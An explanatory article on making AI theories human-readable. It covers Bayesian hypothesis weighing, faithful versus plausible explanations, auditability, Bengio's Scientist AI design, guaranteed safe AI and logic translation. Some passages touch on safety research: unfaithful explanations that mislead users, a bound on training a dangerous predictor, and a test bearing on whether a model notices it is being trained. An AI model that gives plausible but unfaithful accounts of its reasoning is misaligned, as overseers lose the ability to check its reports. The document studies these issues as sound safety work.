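# Human-readable hypotheses in AI: stating a machine's theories in logic or natural language

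## What it means for a machine's theory to be readable

A human-readable hypothesis is an explanation of data in a form that a person can follow, such as a logical rule, a short program or a sentence of ordinary English. A theory is a coherent set of such statements. Most AI systems today instead store what they have learned as very large arrays of numbers inside a neural network. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that became a field in 1991, produces readable hypotheses by searching for logical rules that fit a set of examples. More recently, researchers have used large language models to propose hypotheses in English.

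Readable theories are useful to scientists, who can question and dispute them. For example, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a system that compared pairs of drugs and produced rules about which chemical groups, at which positions on the molecule, made one drug more active than another. Safety researchers hope that readable theories will also make a system's errors easier to catch, though whether that hope is justified depends on much more than clear prose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions with probabilities, pursue no goals, and be able to return the statements behind an answer.

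### Vectors and propositions

A neural network passes information between stages of its computation in latent vectors, lists of numbers that affect what the network does but have no stated meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studies such vectors in Anthropic's Claude models and describes them as rich in information but opaque to human readers because they are raw numbers.

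A proposition is true or false, so a person can deny it, work out what follows from it, or look for a counterexample. None of this makes sense for a list of numbers like (0.31, −1.20, 0.07), even though the list may hold far more detail than any sentence would and may help a neural network predict the next word very well.

The usual method of sorting texts by subject turns each text into a vector, groups nearby vectors, and describes each group by its average. Someone then reads a few samples from each group and tries to spot a common subject. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each group by a phrase, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", that is either true or false of any given text. These phrases are easier to understand than averages, but a readable phrase can still be inaccurate. In a test on encyclopedia entries whose true topics the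 researchers knew, the closest match to the topic "politics" was "a political figure", which picked out nearly the same entries (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The closest match to "artist" was "music", which scored 0.37.

### The same claim in four forms

Suppose a grower has twelve trays of seedlings. Some got salt, some stood in the shade, and some wilted. The grower can state a hypothesis about them in several ways.

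The smallest piece of a readable theory is a predicate, a property or relation that is true or false of particular things. "Salted" is a predicate, and logicians write salted(tray3) to say that tray 3 is salted.

A rule links predicates. In logic programming notation, `wilts(T) :- salted(T), unshaded(T)` means that any tray T wilts if it is salted and unshaded. Cropper and Dumančić give an example that starts with a table of four people, their jobs, and whether they enjoy lego, and ends with the rule that a person is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. They point out that a neural network learner would produce a table of numbers weighting the features from the same data.

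A program is a set of instructions that a computer can run. For the trays, a program might return 0.9 if the tray is salted and unshaded, and 0.1 otherwise. A set of logical rules can also be a program. For example, two rules are enough to find the last item of a list of any length. If nothing follows the first item, the first item is the last. Otherwise, the last item of the list is the last item of what follows the first.

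Finally, a hypothesis can be stated in natural language, as in "salted, unshaded trays wilt". In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) built a system whose hypotheses are all English phrases like this. Given the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, it should arrive at something like "powers of two".

These four are similar but don't make quite the same claim. The logical rule allows no exceptions, so one salted, unshaded tray that stays upright refutes it. The program allows exceptions and specifies how often to expect them. The English sentence also allows exceptions, as "dogs bark" does, but the reader has to guess how many.

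### Weighing three hypotheses about the trays

H1 is "salted, unshaded trays wilt", H2 is "unshaded trays wilt", and H3 is "salted trays wilt". Under each hypothesis, a tray wilts with probability 0.9 if it meets the condition and 0.1 otherwise. If the trays are independent given a hypothesis, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities for the individual trays.

| Trays | Number wilted | Under H1 | Under H2 | Under H3 |
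|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 salted, unshaded | 4 | 0.9⁴ | 0.9⁴ | 0.9⁴ |
| 2 salted, shaded | 0 | 0.9² | 0.9² | 0.1² |
| 4 unsalted, unshaded | 1 | 0.1 × 0.9³ | 0.9 × 0.1³ | 0.1 × 0.9³ |
| 2 unsalted, shaded | 0 | 0.9² | 0.9² | 0.9² |
| All 12 (product) | 5 | 0.0314 | 0.000387 | 0.000387 |

The bottom row gives each hypothesis's likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate, and readers could indeed mistake 0.0314 for the probability that H1 is true. The number is small because any exact record of twelve trays is improbable, even under a good hypothesis. The likelihoods matter relative to each other. H1 gets one tray wrong (the unsalted one that wilted), while H2 and H3 get three wrong each. Each extra error divides the likelihood by nine, so the likelihoods of H1, H2 and H3 are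 in the ratio 81:1:1.

To get from there to the probability of a hypothesis takes a prior, the probability the hypothesis had before anyone looked at the data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Since P(data) is the same for all three hypotheses, multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posteriors. With equal priors, H1 has a posterior of 81/83, or about 0.98, and H2 and H3 have 1/83 each.

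Now a new tray arrives, salted and shaded. H1 and H2 put its chance of wilting at 0.1, and H3 puts it at 0.9. One could simply go with H1, the winner, and answer 0.1. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that analysts who pick one model and carry on as if it had generated the data become overconfident, because they forget that the choice of model was itself uncertain. The remedy is to average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) write out this sum for any number of models, and Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, prescribes it for any question at all. For the new tray:

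(81/83 × 0.1) + (1/83 × 0.1) + (1/83 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

Averaging hardly mattered here because the data favored H1 so strongly. It matters more for a grower who starts out thinking H1 is very unlikely. If H1 has a prior of 0.01 and the other hypotheses split the rest evenly, the same twelve trays raise H1's probability only to 0.45. H1 is still the most probable hypothesis, and using it alone still gives 0.1, but averaging now gives 0.32.

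The results depend heavily on the figures 0.9 and 0.1, which appear nowhere in "salted, unshaded trays wilt", so someone who reads only the sentences can easily miss them. Replacing them with 0.7 and 0.3, while keeping the English and the data the same, lowers the posterior of H1 from 0.98 to 0.73 and raises the averaged answer for the new tray from 0.11 to 0.35.

The other is that 0.98 is H1's share among only the three candidates considered. A fourth could be H1 with a special exception for the one unsalted tray that wilted. This patched hypothesis predicts every tray correctly, and its likelihood is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, nine times that of H1. Nearly everyone would still prefer H1. That preference has to come from the prior, which is commonly set to favour hypotheses with a short description length, the number of bits it takes to write them down.

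Researchers have done this sort of calculation with much larger sets of hypotheses. *A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning* (2008) applies Bayesian inference to a language of logical rules, as a model of how people learn categories, and reports good agreement with people's judgments. Ellis uses hypotheses written in English. For number concepts, the likelihood depends mainly on how many numbers a hypothesis covers. Between 1 and 100 there are seven powers of two and fifty even numbers, so if the examples are random draws from the concept and there is no noise, the sequence 16, 8, 2, 64 is about 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". Because nobody can list every English phrase, Ellis gives a language model the examples, has it propose tens or hundreds of phrases, and weights each by its prior times its likelihood. A phrase that the model never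 proposes gets no weight, however good it is.

### Readable, faithful, auditable

Suppose the grower buys a system that displays the sentence "salted, unshaded trays wilt (0.98)" and outputs 0.11 for the new tray. The grower can read the sentence but can't tell from the screen whether it has anything to do with the 0.11. The system may have run the calculation above. Or a neural network may have produced the 0.11 from its vectors, while a second network, trained to write what growers find convincing, produced the sentence.

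Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge using a model to predict reoffending might mistake such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for the fluent explanations that language models now write.

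Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not test whether it reflects how the model decided, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better, because a highlighted comma looks like nonsense and would make them doubt the model's answer, but the highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model decided.

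Better evidence comes from changing the hypothesis and watching the prediction. If the grower's system computes its answers from H1, then replacing H1 with H3, at H1's weight, should raise the answer for a salted, shaded tray from about 0.1 to about 0.9. If the answer stays at 0.11, the system isn't computing its answers from H1. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat a real experiment of this kind as the best available standard. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they suppressed it and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the experiment is limited because the features belonged to a substitute network built to imitate the original model. But the changed answer came from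 the original model, and a wrong account of the feature would probably have failed the test.

Šekrst and Geld criticize the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector in English and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The reconstruction objective does not require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the vector. The text stays in English because training begins from a suitable starting point and penalizes drifting from it. The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage that refers to a dynasty, a description might name a particular king whom the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a sentence can contain enough to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. They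 are right about the training objective, but their point is less damaging to the method as a whole, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran interventions showing that the descriptions have some influence on the model's output, though a limited one. They edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became "mouse", converted the edit back into a vector, and fed it to the model, which changed its rhyme roughly half the time.

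Faithfulness comes in degrees, then, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs. They also don't assume that "inherently interpretable" designs are faithful. Ellis's system is an example of why. It computes its predictions from its hypotheses, but a language model first translates each English phrase into a Python program, which does the scoring. If the model translates "numbers around 20" as "15 to 25", someone reading only the English can't tell that it chose that range.

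A system is auditable if a person can find its errors by checking what it states. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, use the word more broadly, for the capacity of a system and its surrounding processes to be independently evaluated against standards set in advance. They distinguish this from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it works). They say both help, but a system may be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. For example, a forecaster with secret methods can be audited if there is a dated record of every forecast to compare with what happened.

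Conversely, the grower's system might be readable and perfectly faithful, but the grower might have lost the notes on which trays got salt. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list what someone must specify before a claim about an AI agent can be judged: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. In their invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Once the firm has specified these details, a single email sent without an approved permission contradicts the claim. If the log that should hold the permission is gone, no one can determine whether that email contradicts the claim.

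Zhao and colleagues write about the conduct of software agents, but hypotheses about seedlings need the same treatment. "Salted, unshaded trays wilt" is about as readable as a hypothesis can be, but it does not specify what counts as wilted, who judged it, or which trays H1 covers. It also does not specify how many upright trays would count against H1, since even under H1, one in ten salted, unshaded trays should stay upright.

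### What there is to inspect

A person checking the grower's system could look at:

- the sentence, which might be false, or might mean something different to the system and to the reader;
- its probability, which might be too high because of a generous prior or because a better hypothesis never made the list;
- the computation behind the probability, including the 0.9 and 0.1, the translation from English into something that can score a tray, and the averaging that produced the answer.

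Most systems that display a hypothesis show only the sentence, sometimes with a number. To build one that offers all three, designers must first decide which parts of the theory have to be readable, then choose a language to write them in. The hypotheses can come from human experts, a search through examples, or a language model. They then need probabilities, a prior that sets how strongly to favor simpler ones, and a way of scoring them against data, which is harder when the scorer is a neural network. Finally, someone has to test whether the system and its readers interpret the words the same way, because until then, an audit of the stated theory reveals little about the system.

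## What the Scientist AI proposals require of a theory

The Scientist AI design requires theories to be readable, but does not require this of most answers computed from them. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of neural networks who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan in prose, and the mathematics followed in July 2026.

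### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories to explain observations. Each theory consists of statements, in English or a formal language, with causal links between them. Ideally, the model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories as in the grower's calculation.

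Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division with the board game Go. The rules are a complete world model of the game and fit on a page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play from them, and strong play takes a large neural network. Everyday questions have the same problem. It is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining, but estimating how likely rain is, given wet grass, requires adding up all the other ways grass gets wet, including causes not named in the question, such as sprinklers. The sum is usually too long to carry out, so a neural network learns to approximate it, training partly on cases generated from the theories.

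### The event and the words for it

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Suppose a model completing a grower's notebook assigns 4 percent to "tray 13 wilted", 2 percent to "tray 13 drooped" and 1 percent to "tray 13 went limp". Neither these figures nor their sum is the chance that tray 13 will wilt, because growers write more about wilted trays than about healthy ones. Telling the model to make only true statements doesn't help much. As Bengio and colleagues point out, people instructed to be truthful still lie and make mistakes, and a model of human text will reflect that.

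The proposals therefore call for theories and queries made up of statements that are true or false, so that a probability applies to an event rather than to a particular wording of it. This also allows us to calculate how likely an argument is to hold. For example, an argument might have three steps: the compost is salty (0.8), the roots then can't take up enough water (0.9), and the tray then wilts (0.9). The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in those sentences would give a far smaller number, which would usually shrink further if someone made the same argument in more words.

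Most data are in words, which must first be turned into statements. Even the short-term version of the 2025 plan, which adapts existing language models, includes learning to make this conversion.

### Short theories, opaque answers

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a machine's theories to be readable. They argue that the prior favors short theories, the data favor theories that predict well, and limited computing power favors theories that take little computation to use. They expect these pressures to produce something like human science, with concise mechanisms that each link an effect to a few direct causes. Such causal theories are sparse, so a theory of the seedlings would make wilting depend on salt and shade and leave out the tray's color and the day of the week.

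Sparseness is a good reason to hope a theory will be readable, since a person can check one mechanism at a time. Shortness is a weaker reason, because programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code produce programs that hardly anyone can follow. A machine could also shorten a theory by defining a new term with a dense formula and using it throughout. Whether a theory is short depends on the language it is written in, which the 2025 paper leaves open.

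The generator could also write the parameters of a specialized machine learning predictor into a theory when no compact theory is available. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort, because such a theory would be long. But a theory is penalized for its length only once, while better predictions improve its score on every observation. A gain of a tenth of a bit on each of ten million observations offsets a million bits of extra length. With enough data, an opaque theory can beat a readable one that predicts slightly worse.

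The Scientist AI proposals concede that the inference machine's quick answers, often more precise than the explanations, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a stream by eye and can't put the judgment into words. To address this, they propose letting users question any part of a justification and get a more detailed one.

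### From statements to causal programs

Bengio and colleagues rebuilt the design in 2026, starting from what they call valid statements, which are propositions about the world such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each has its own variable, equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is a valid statement, but "Red is the best color" is not.

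Every record in the training data must then be one of two kinds. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, the venue and the time. This sorting, called contextualization, treats nearly all ordinary text as communication acts. Factual observations and hypotheses are both written in factual syntax, as plain assertions with no speaker attached. Writing "compound C has property P" in this form lets the system give the claim a probability without committing to its truth.

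The line between factual statements and communication acts is less sharp than the definition implies. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it isn't a measurement, a program's output or a theorem. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories enter the data as communication acts, but they let the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements a factual meaning. The system treats every factual observation as certain, so an auditor would want to see early on which statements the designers chose.

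A theory in this framework is a causal model, W. For each variable v, W specifies the direct causes (the "parents" of v), some random noise, and a function that combines them:

v = f(parents of v, noise)

The variable "tray 3 wilts" might have "tray 3 is salted" and "tray 3 is shaded" as its parents, with noise that reverses the expected result one time in ten. There are too many statements to list all the equations, so W is a program that takes the name of a variable and returns its function. W is also a true-or-false variable, true if all its equations hold, so the system can give a probability to a whole theory as it does to a sentence. Two differently written theories can both be true if they describe the same model. Other theories may be impossible to tell apart. For example, no data will show whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse.

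The correct answer to a query is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ stands for the n records and P₀ for the prior, which gives every causal model some probability. Dₙ includes the fact that these particular statements were the ones recorded, so a good theory also has to account for what people choose to measure and say.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor, Q, is a neural network that approximates this posterior. It takes a query and returns a number, and it keeps no memory from one query to the next. It can answer directly, or it can work with the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes a few unobserved statements that might bear on the query. The Explainer has no say in whether they are true. The Predictor gives them probabilities, draws truth values accordingly, answers the query for each draw, and averages:

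Q(y | x) ≈ (1/m) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, zₘ)]

Here z₁ to zₘ are the m draws. Suppose someone asks whether a new tray will wilt, and the Explainer proposes "the compost in this tray is salty". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.7, and puts the chance of wilting at 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. With many draws the average approaches 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. The system can return the statement along with the answer, so a grower whose tests found no salt in the compost knows what to correct.

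This gives a reader more than the quick answer does, but 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1 are also quick answers from a neural network, so the 2025 concession applies to them too. A reader can see which statements the 0.66 depends on, but has to ask for another explanation to see why the Predictor gave the first one 0.7. The reader also sees only part of a theory. A sample from the 2025 world model describes a piece of a causal model, and the 2026 Explainer gives a small set of statements, sometimes with the causal links between them.

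When a query involves a communication act asserting X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for it. The Predictor can still conclude that the author would have written X even if it were false. Bengio and colleagues already treated X as one possible cause of "someone wrote X" in the 2025 paper, alongside others such as the author's intentions.

### One claim, from web page to probability

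Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization stores this statement as a communication act, with its source and date. The record is true because the Society did make the statement. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate variable, T.

In training, the Explainer must propose T as a reason why the Society wrote the sentence. It might also propose that the Society needs to explain falling objects without gravity. Suppose the rest of the data give T a probability of one in a million, and the Society would publish the sentence with probability 0.9 if T were true and 0.8 if it were false. Reading the sentence then multiplies the odds on T by 0.9/0.8, raising its probability to about 1.1 in a million. A source that is about as likely to publish a claim whether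 or not it is true provides little evidence for it. The metadata are included so that the system can learn which sources are like that.

Refuting T takes many measurements together. Bengio and colleagues likewise attribute its negligible probability to its incoherence with the bulk of the data. An accelerometer resting on the ground reads 9.8 m/s² upward, just as T predicts. But gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, and a rigid disc accelerating upward would not produce that difference.

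After training, the model should assign a probability close to zero to the query "T", but it could assign 0.95 to "the Society's next edition will repeat T". A model trained only to continue the Society's text would learn to produce T, and nothing in its training would teach it to distinguish whether T is true from whether the Society will repeat it.

In general relativity, the ground does accelerate upward relative to a freely falling object, so a physicist could accept the sentence on one reading. In the 2026 design, such ambiguity should appear as uncertainty, which assumes that the Predictor can interpret the words well enough to detect it.

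### What is required, assumed and proved

| Part of the 2026 design | Status |
|---|---|
| A process that sorts raw text into factual observations and communication acts | Requirement, with no finished algorithm |
| At least one correct causal model among those considered | Requirement |
| Data that eventually reveal as much about the causal model as observation can | Requirement |
| A training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes | Requirement |
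| The leading theories explain what people say partly by facts about the world | Assumption |
| The Predictor allows for the intended reading of statements | Assumption |
| The Predictor converges on the posterior for the queries it will receive | Assumption |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved, given convergence |
| Training seldom produces a dangerous Predictor | Upper bound proved, given a further requirement; its smallness argued informally |

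The proofs are short and depend mostly on their assumptions. With a tolerance of 0.1, an overconfidence failure is a query where the Predictor answers above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90, or answers below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.10. Any such answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, and the convergence assumption is that errors of that size become rare. Overconfidence therefore becomes rare if the assumption holds, but the proof gives no independent reason to believe that it does. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

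The safety result has a similar structure. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, and the factor by which training could increase that fraction. They argue that both are small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. The proof doesn't depend on anyone reading a theory, so any safety benefit from readable hypotheses needs a separate argument.

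The assumption that matters most for readable theories is that facts about the world will explain what people report. The argument is that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs. If compound C really has property P, that one fact explains reports from many laboratories in many languages, while a theory made only of reports has to account for each separately. This is persuasive for chemistry but less so for a rumor that a thousand websites have copied, because the copying explains all thousand reports just as economically. The framework can represent copying, but then there is very little evidence about whether the rumor is true, and the answer should be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say the same about weakly supported statements. They recommend testing the assumption by inspecting the Explainer's proposals and comparing answers to "X" and "someone said X", but they report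 no such tests.

### Doubts about building it

Some philosophers hold that moral claims are neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues argue that a pipeline that sorts claims need not take sides, since everyone can agree on whether a given person said "torture is wrong". The pipeline can store the remark as a fact about what that person said. But the compulsory rule also calls for "torture is wrong" as a variable in its own right, and every variable has to be true or false, so the pipeline must decide which remarks are claims about the world before it can apply the rule. The damage is limited because the accuracy guarantees cover only claims with a definite truth value.

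*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post about the 2025 plan, raises the more practical difficulty of learning causes without acting. If salt and wilting occur together, salt may cause wilting, wilting may lead to salt, a third thing may cause both, or someone may have recorded only the trays where both occurred. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge and not a scientist.

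The two Scientist AI papers contain a better reply. The training data can include experiments that people have already carried out, and the system averages over causal models that the data can't tell apart, so it never has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to propose experiments that would distinguish the leading theories, and people would then perform or simulate those experiments. The remaining objection is mostly about speed, because the critic expects laboratories whose AI systems explore for themselves to stay ahead.

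The post also argues that training on human text leads back to a model that can play a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to address this by presenting such a character's words as something to explain. Because of the same risk, Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model. They argue that a system confined to true-or-false statements can, in principle, still do everything language models can. For any unfinished text, one can define a statement that is true if the next word is "wilted", another for "drooped", and so on, and the probabilities of these statements reproduce ordinary next-word prediction. They leave open whether current training methods could achieve this in practice.

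Experiments still lag behind the design. As of 2025, researchers had generated causal models from an approximate posterior only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for small networks. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental paper, which tested existing language models. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activations while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test whether a Scientist AI would find good theories.

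LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### World models that a proof can use

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, 2024) requires more than readable statements. It calls for a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out some route to harm, a system with a valid proof can still be dangerous. The paper therefore requires the model to cover all future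 effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

World models range from opaque to fully formal. A network trained end to end to predict text has no explicit hypotheses to inspect. The Scientist AI has explicit causes and effects, but many of its statements are in English, which two readers may understand differently. A formal model removes that ambiguity, and a proof can refer to it. The strongest guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe is a proof that the system always meets the specification. The next strongest is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation, which is roughly what a Scientist AI could offer.

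Formal languages limit what a theory can express. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls building a formal language that maps onto reality extremely difficult, if not impossible. The Scientist AI largely avoids this problem because its theories can be stated in English. Guaranteed safe AI can't avoid it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalize in general.

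David Dalrymple took these ideas to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of ambitious research, as a program called Safeguarded AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning because leading AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a new statement of the program's aims, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for that work went instead to tools for mathematical modeling and verification. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the program is due to end in 2027.

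The tools are meant to give many existing modeling languages a common mathematical foundation. Ammann expects AI agents to use them more than people do, so the plan is to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. Software can check the proofs, but people still have to examine the specifications and assumptions. A separate strand of the program funds ways to show these reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In this approach, people need tools to read a formal theory, whereas the Scientist AI's statements are supposed to be readable as written.

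## Choosing a language: logic, programs or English

The Scientist AI papers allow theories to be written in English or in a formal language. The choice affects what can be stated in a theory, how much a computer can work out from it, and whether two readers will interpret it the same way.

Take the claim "salted trays wilt unless something shades them". In propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", the grower has to write a separate formula for each tray:

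salted3 ∧ ¬shaded3 → wilts3

This means that if tray 3 is salted and not shaded, it wilts. Covering twelve trays this way takes twelve formulas, and none of them applies to tray 13.

Horn clauses are rules with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion. They can contain variables, so one rule covers every tray:

`wilts(T) :- salted(T), unshaded(T)`

But "unshaded" is now a basic property that somebody has to record. The original claim was that nothing shades the tray, and a Horn clause can't have "nothing shades T" as a condition. Logic programming languages usually handle this by treating whatever they can't prove as false. A tray then counts as unshaded whenever nobody recorded any shade, so incomplete notes can lead to a false prediction of wilting.

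First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and allows "or" and "not" anywhere. With t standing for a tray, the claim becomes:

∀t (salted(t) ∧ ¬∃s shades(s, t) → wilts(t))

In words, if a tray is salted and nothing shades it, it wilts. So if a salted tray stays upright, something must have shaded it, even if nobody knows what. The Horn clause doesn't support that conclusion. Neither version allows exceptions.

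A program can allow exceptions by returning probabilities, such as the 0.9 and 0.1 used earlier. Its author had to make up both numbers, and the 0.1 implies that other trays seldom wilt, which wasn't in the English version. An ordinary program also only predicts wilting from salt and shade. Probabilistic programming languages can also infer the likely causes of a wilted tray.

The English sentence doesn't specify how soon the trays wilt or how much shade is enough, but it is the only version most growers could dispute.

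| Language | What it can state | Whether a computer can work out the consequences | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Combinations of particular statements | Always, but sometimes only in exponential time | Exact structure |
| Horn clauses | General rules with one conclusion | Quickly, if the rules cover a fixed list of things; the search may never end if they can build new things, such as lists | Exact structure, given a policy on missing facts |
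| First-order logic | Claims about all things or some thing, with free use of "or" and "not" | Every consequence has a proof, but the search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end | Exact structure |
| Programs | Anything computable, including probabilities | For one input, by running the program, if it stops; no general method for claims about all inputs | Exact behavior |
| English | Anything people can discuss | No fixed procedure; a person or a language model has to judge | Often vague |

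Logic makes only the structure of a claim exact. The predicate salted(t) is as unclear as the English word "salted" about how much salt a tray must have to count.

### Expressiveness and tractability

In the 1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that designers of languages for representing knowledge in computers have to trade expressiveness against tractability, the ability to compute consequences in a reasonable time. One of their examples was a small language for describing kinds of things. It could express "a person whose friends are all doctors", and a program could quickly check whether one description was more general than another. They then added a single construction to express "a person whose male friends are all doctors". With that addition, every known method for making the same check takes exponential time in the worst case.

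Levesque and Brachman argued that reasoning in an expressive language can be slow because the language lets an author leave things unsaid. "Tray 5 or tray 6 is salted" doesn't specify which, so a program may have to consider both cases. Twenty such statements can produce over a million combinations. Horn clauses can't express this kind of "or", which is a large part of why programs can reason with them quickly.

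First-order logic has a problem beyond slowness, which is that it is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Turing's argument begins by supposing that a program H can always determine whether a given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, runs H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist. First-order formulas can describe each step of a program's run, so that "the program stops" follows from them exactly when the program does stop. A procedure that decided every question in first-order logic could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

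This is less of a problem in practice, because many useful questions have short proofs, and programs for propositional logic routinely solve large problems despite the exponential worst case. But a failed search doesn't settle the question, so a first-order theory may still contain a contradiction even if a checker has looked for one for a week and found none.

Designers can restrict the language to avoid this, but growers will still want to make the claims that the language leaves out and will probably write them in a comment, where no proof procedure will use them. Bengio and colleagues keep the expressive language and give up the guarantee, since their neural network only estimates what follows from a theory.

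### Translating English into logic

A system could also accept claims in English and translate them into logic for a computer to reason with. Early evaluations of how well language models do this disagreed, with one scoring GPT-4 at 52 percent and another at around 80 percent. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, criticize the scoring in both. The lower figure came from checking whether a whole translated story still led to the right conclusion, so one mistranslated sentence could make the whole story fail. The higher figure came from a comparison that can give full marks to a formula with "some" where the correct one has "every". The guidelines for that evaluation's dataset accepted "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim".

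Scores based on overlapping text can also miss serious errors, because swapping "every" for "some" changes only one symbol. In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) use a theorem prover to check that a translation implies what it should and doesn't imply what it shouldn't. When they deliberately damaged translations, the severity of the damage explained 80 percent of the variation in their score, but at most 17 percent of the variation in any earlier score.

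Brunello and colleagues had models translate sentences into logic, giving them the necessary predicates and their meanings, and used a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini translated 94 percent of the sentences correctly in a set of logic exercises and 80 percent in a second dataset. Some of the apparent mistakes in the second dataset were due to wrong reference formulas, which affected 93 of the 302 sentences that two models consistently failed.

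Translating natural language into first-order logic is easier when the model is given the predicates. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that an older model got 55 percent right without a list of predicates and 70 percent with an imperfect list.

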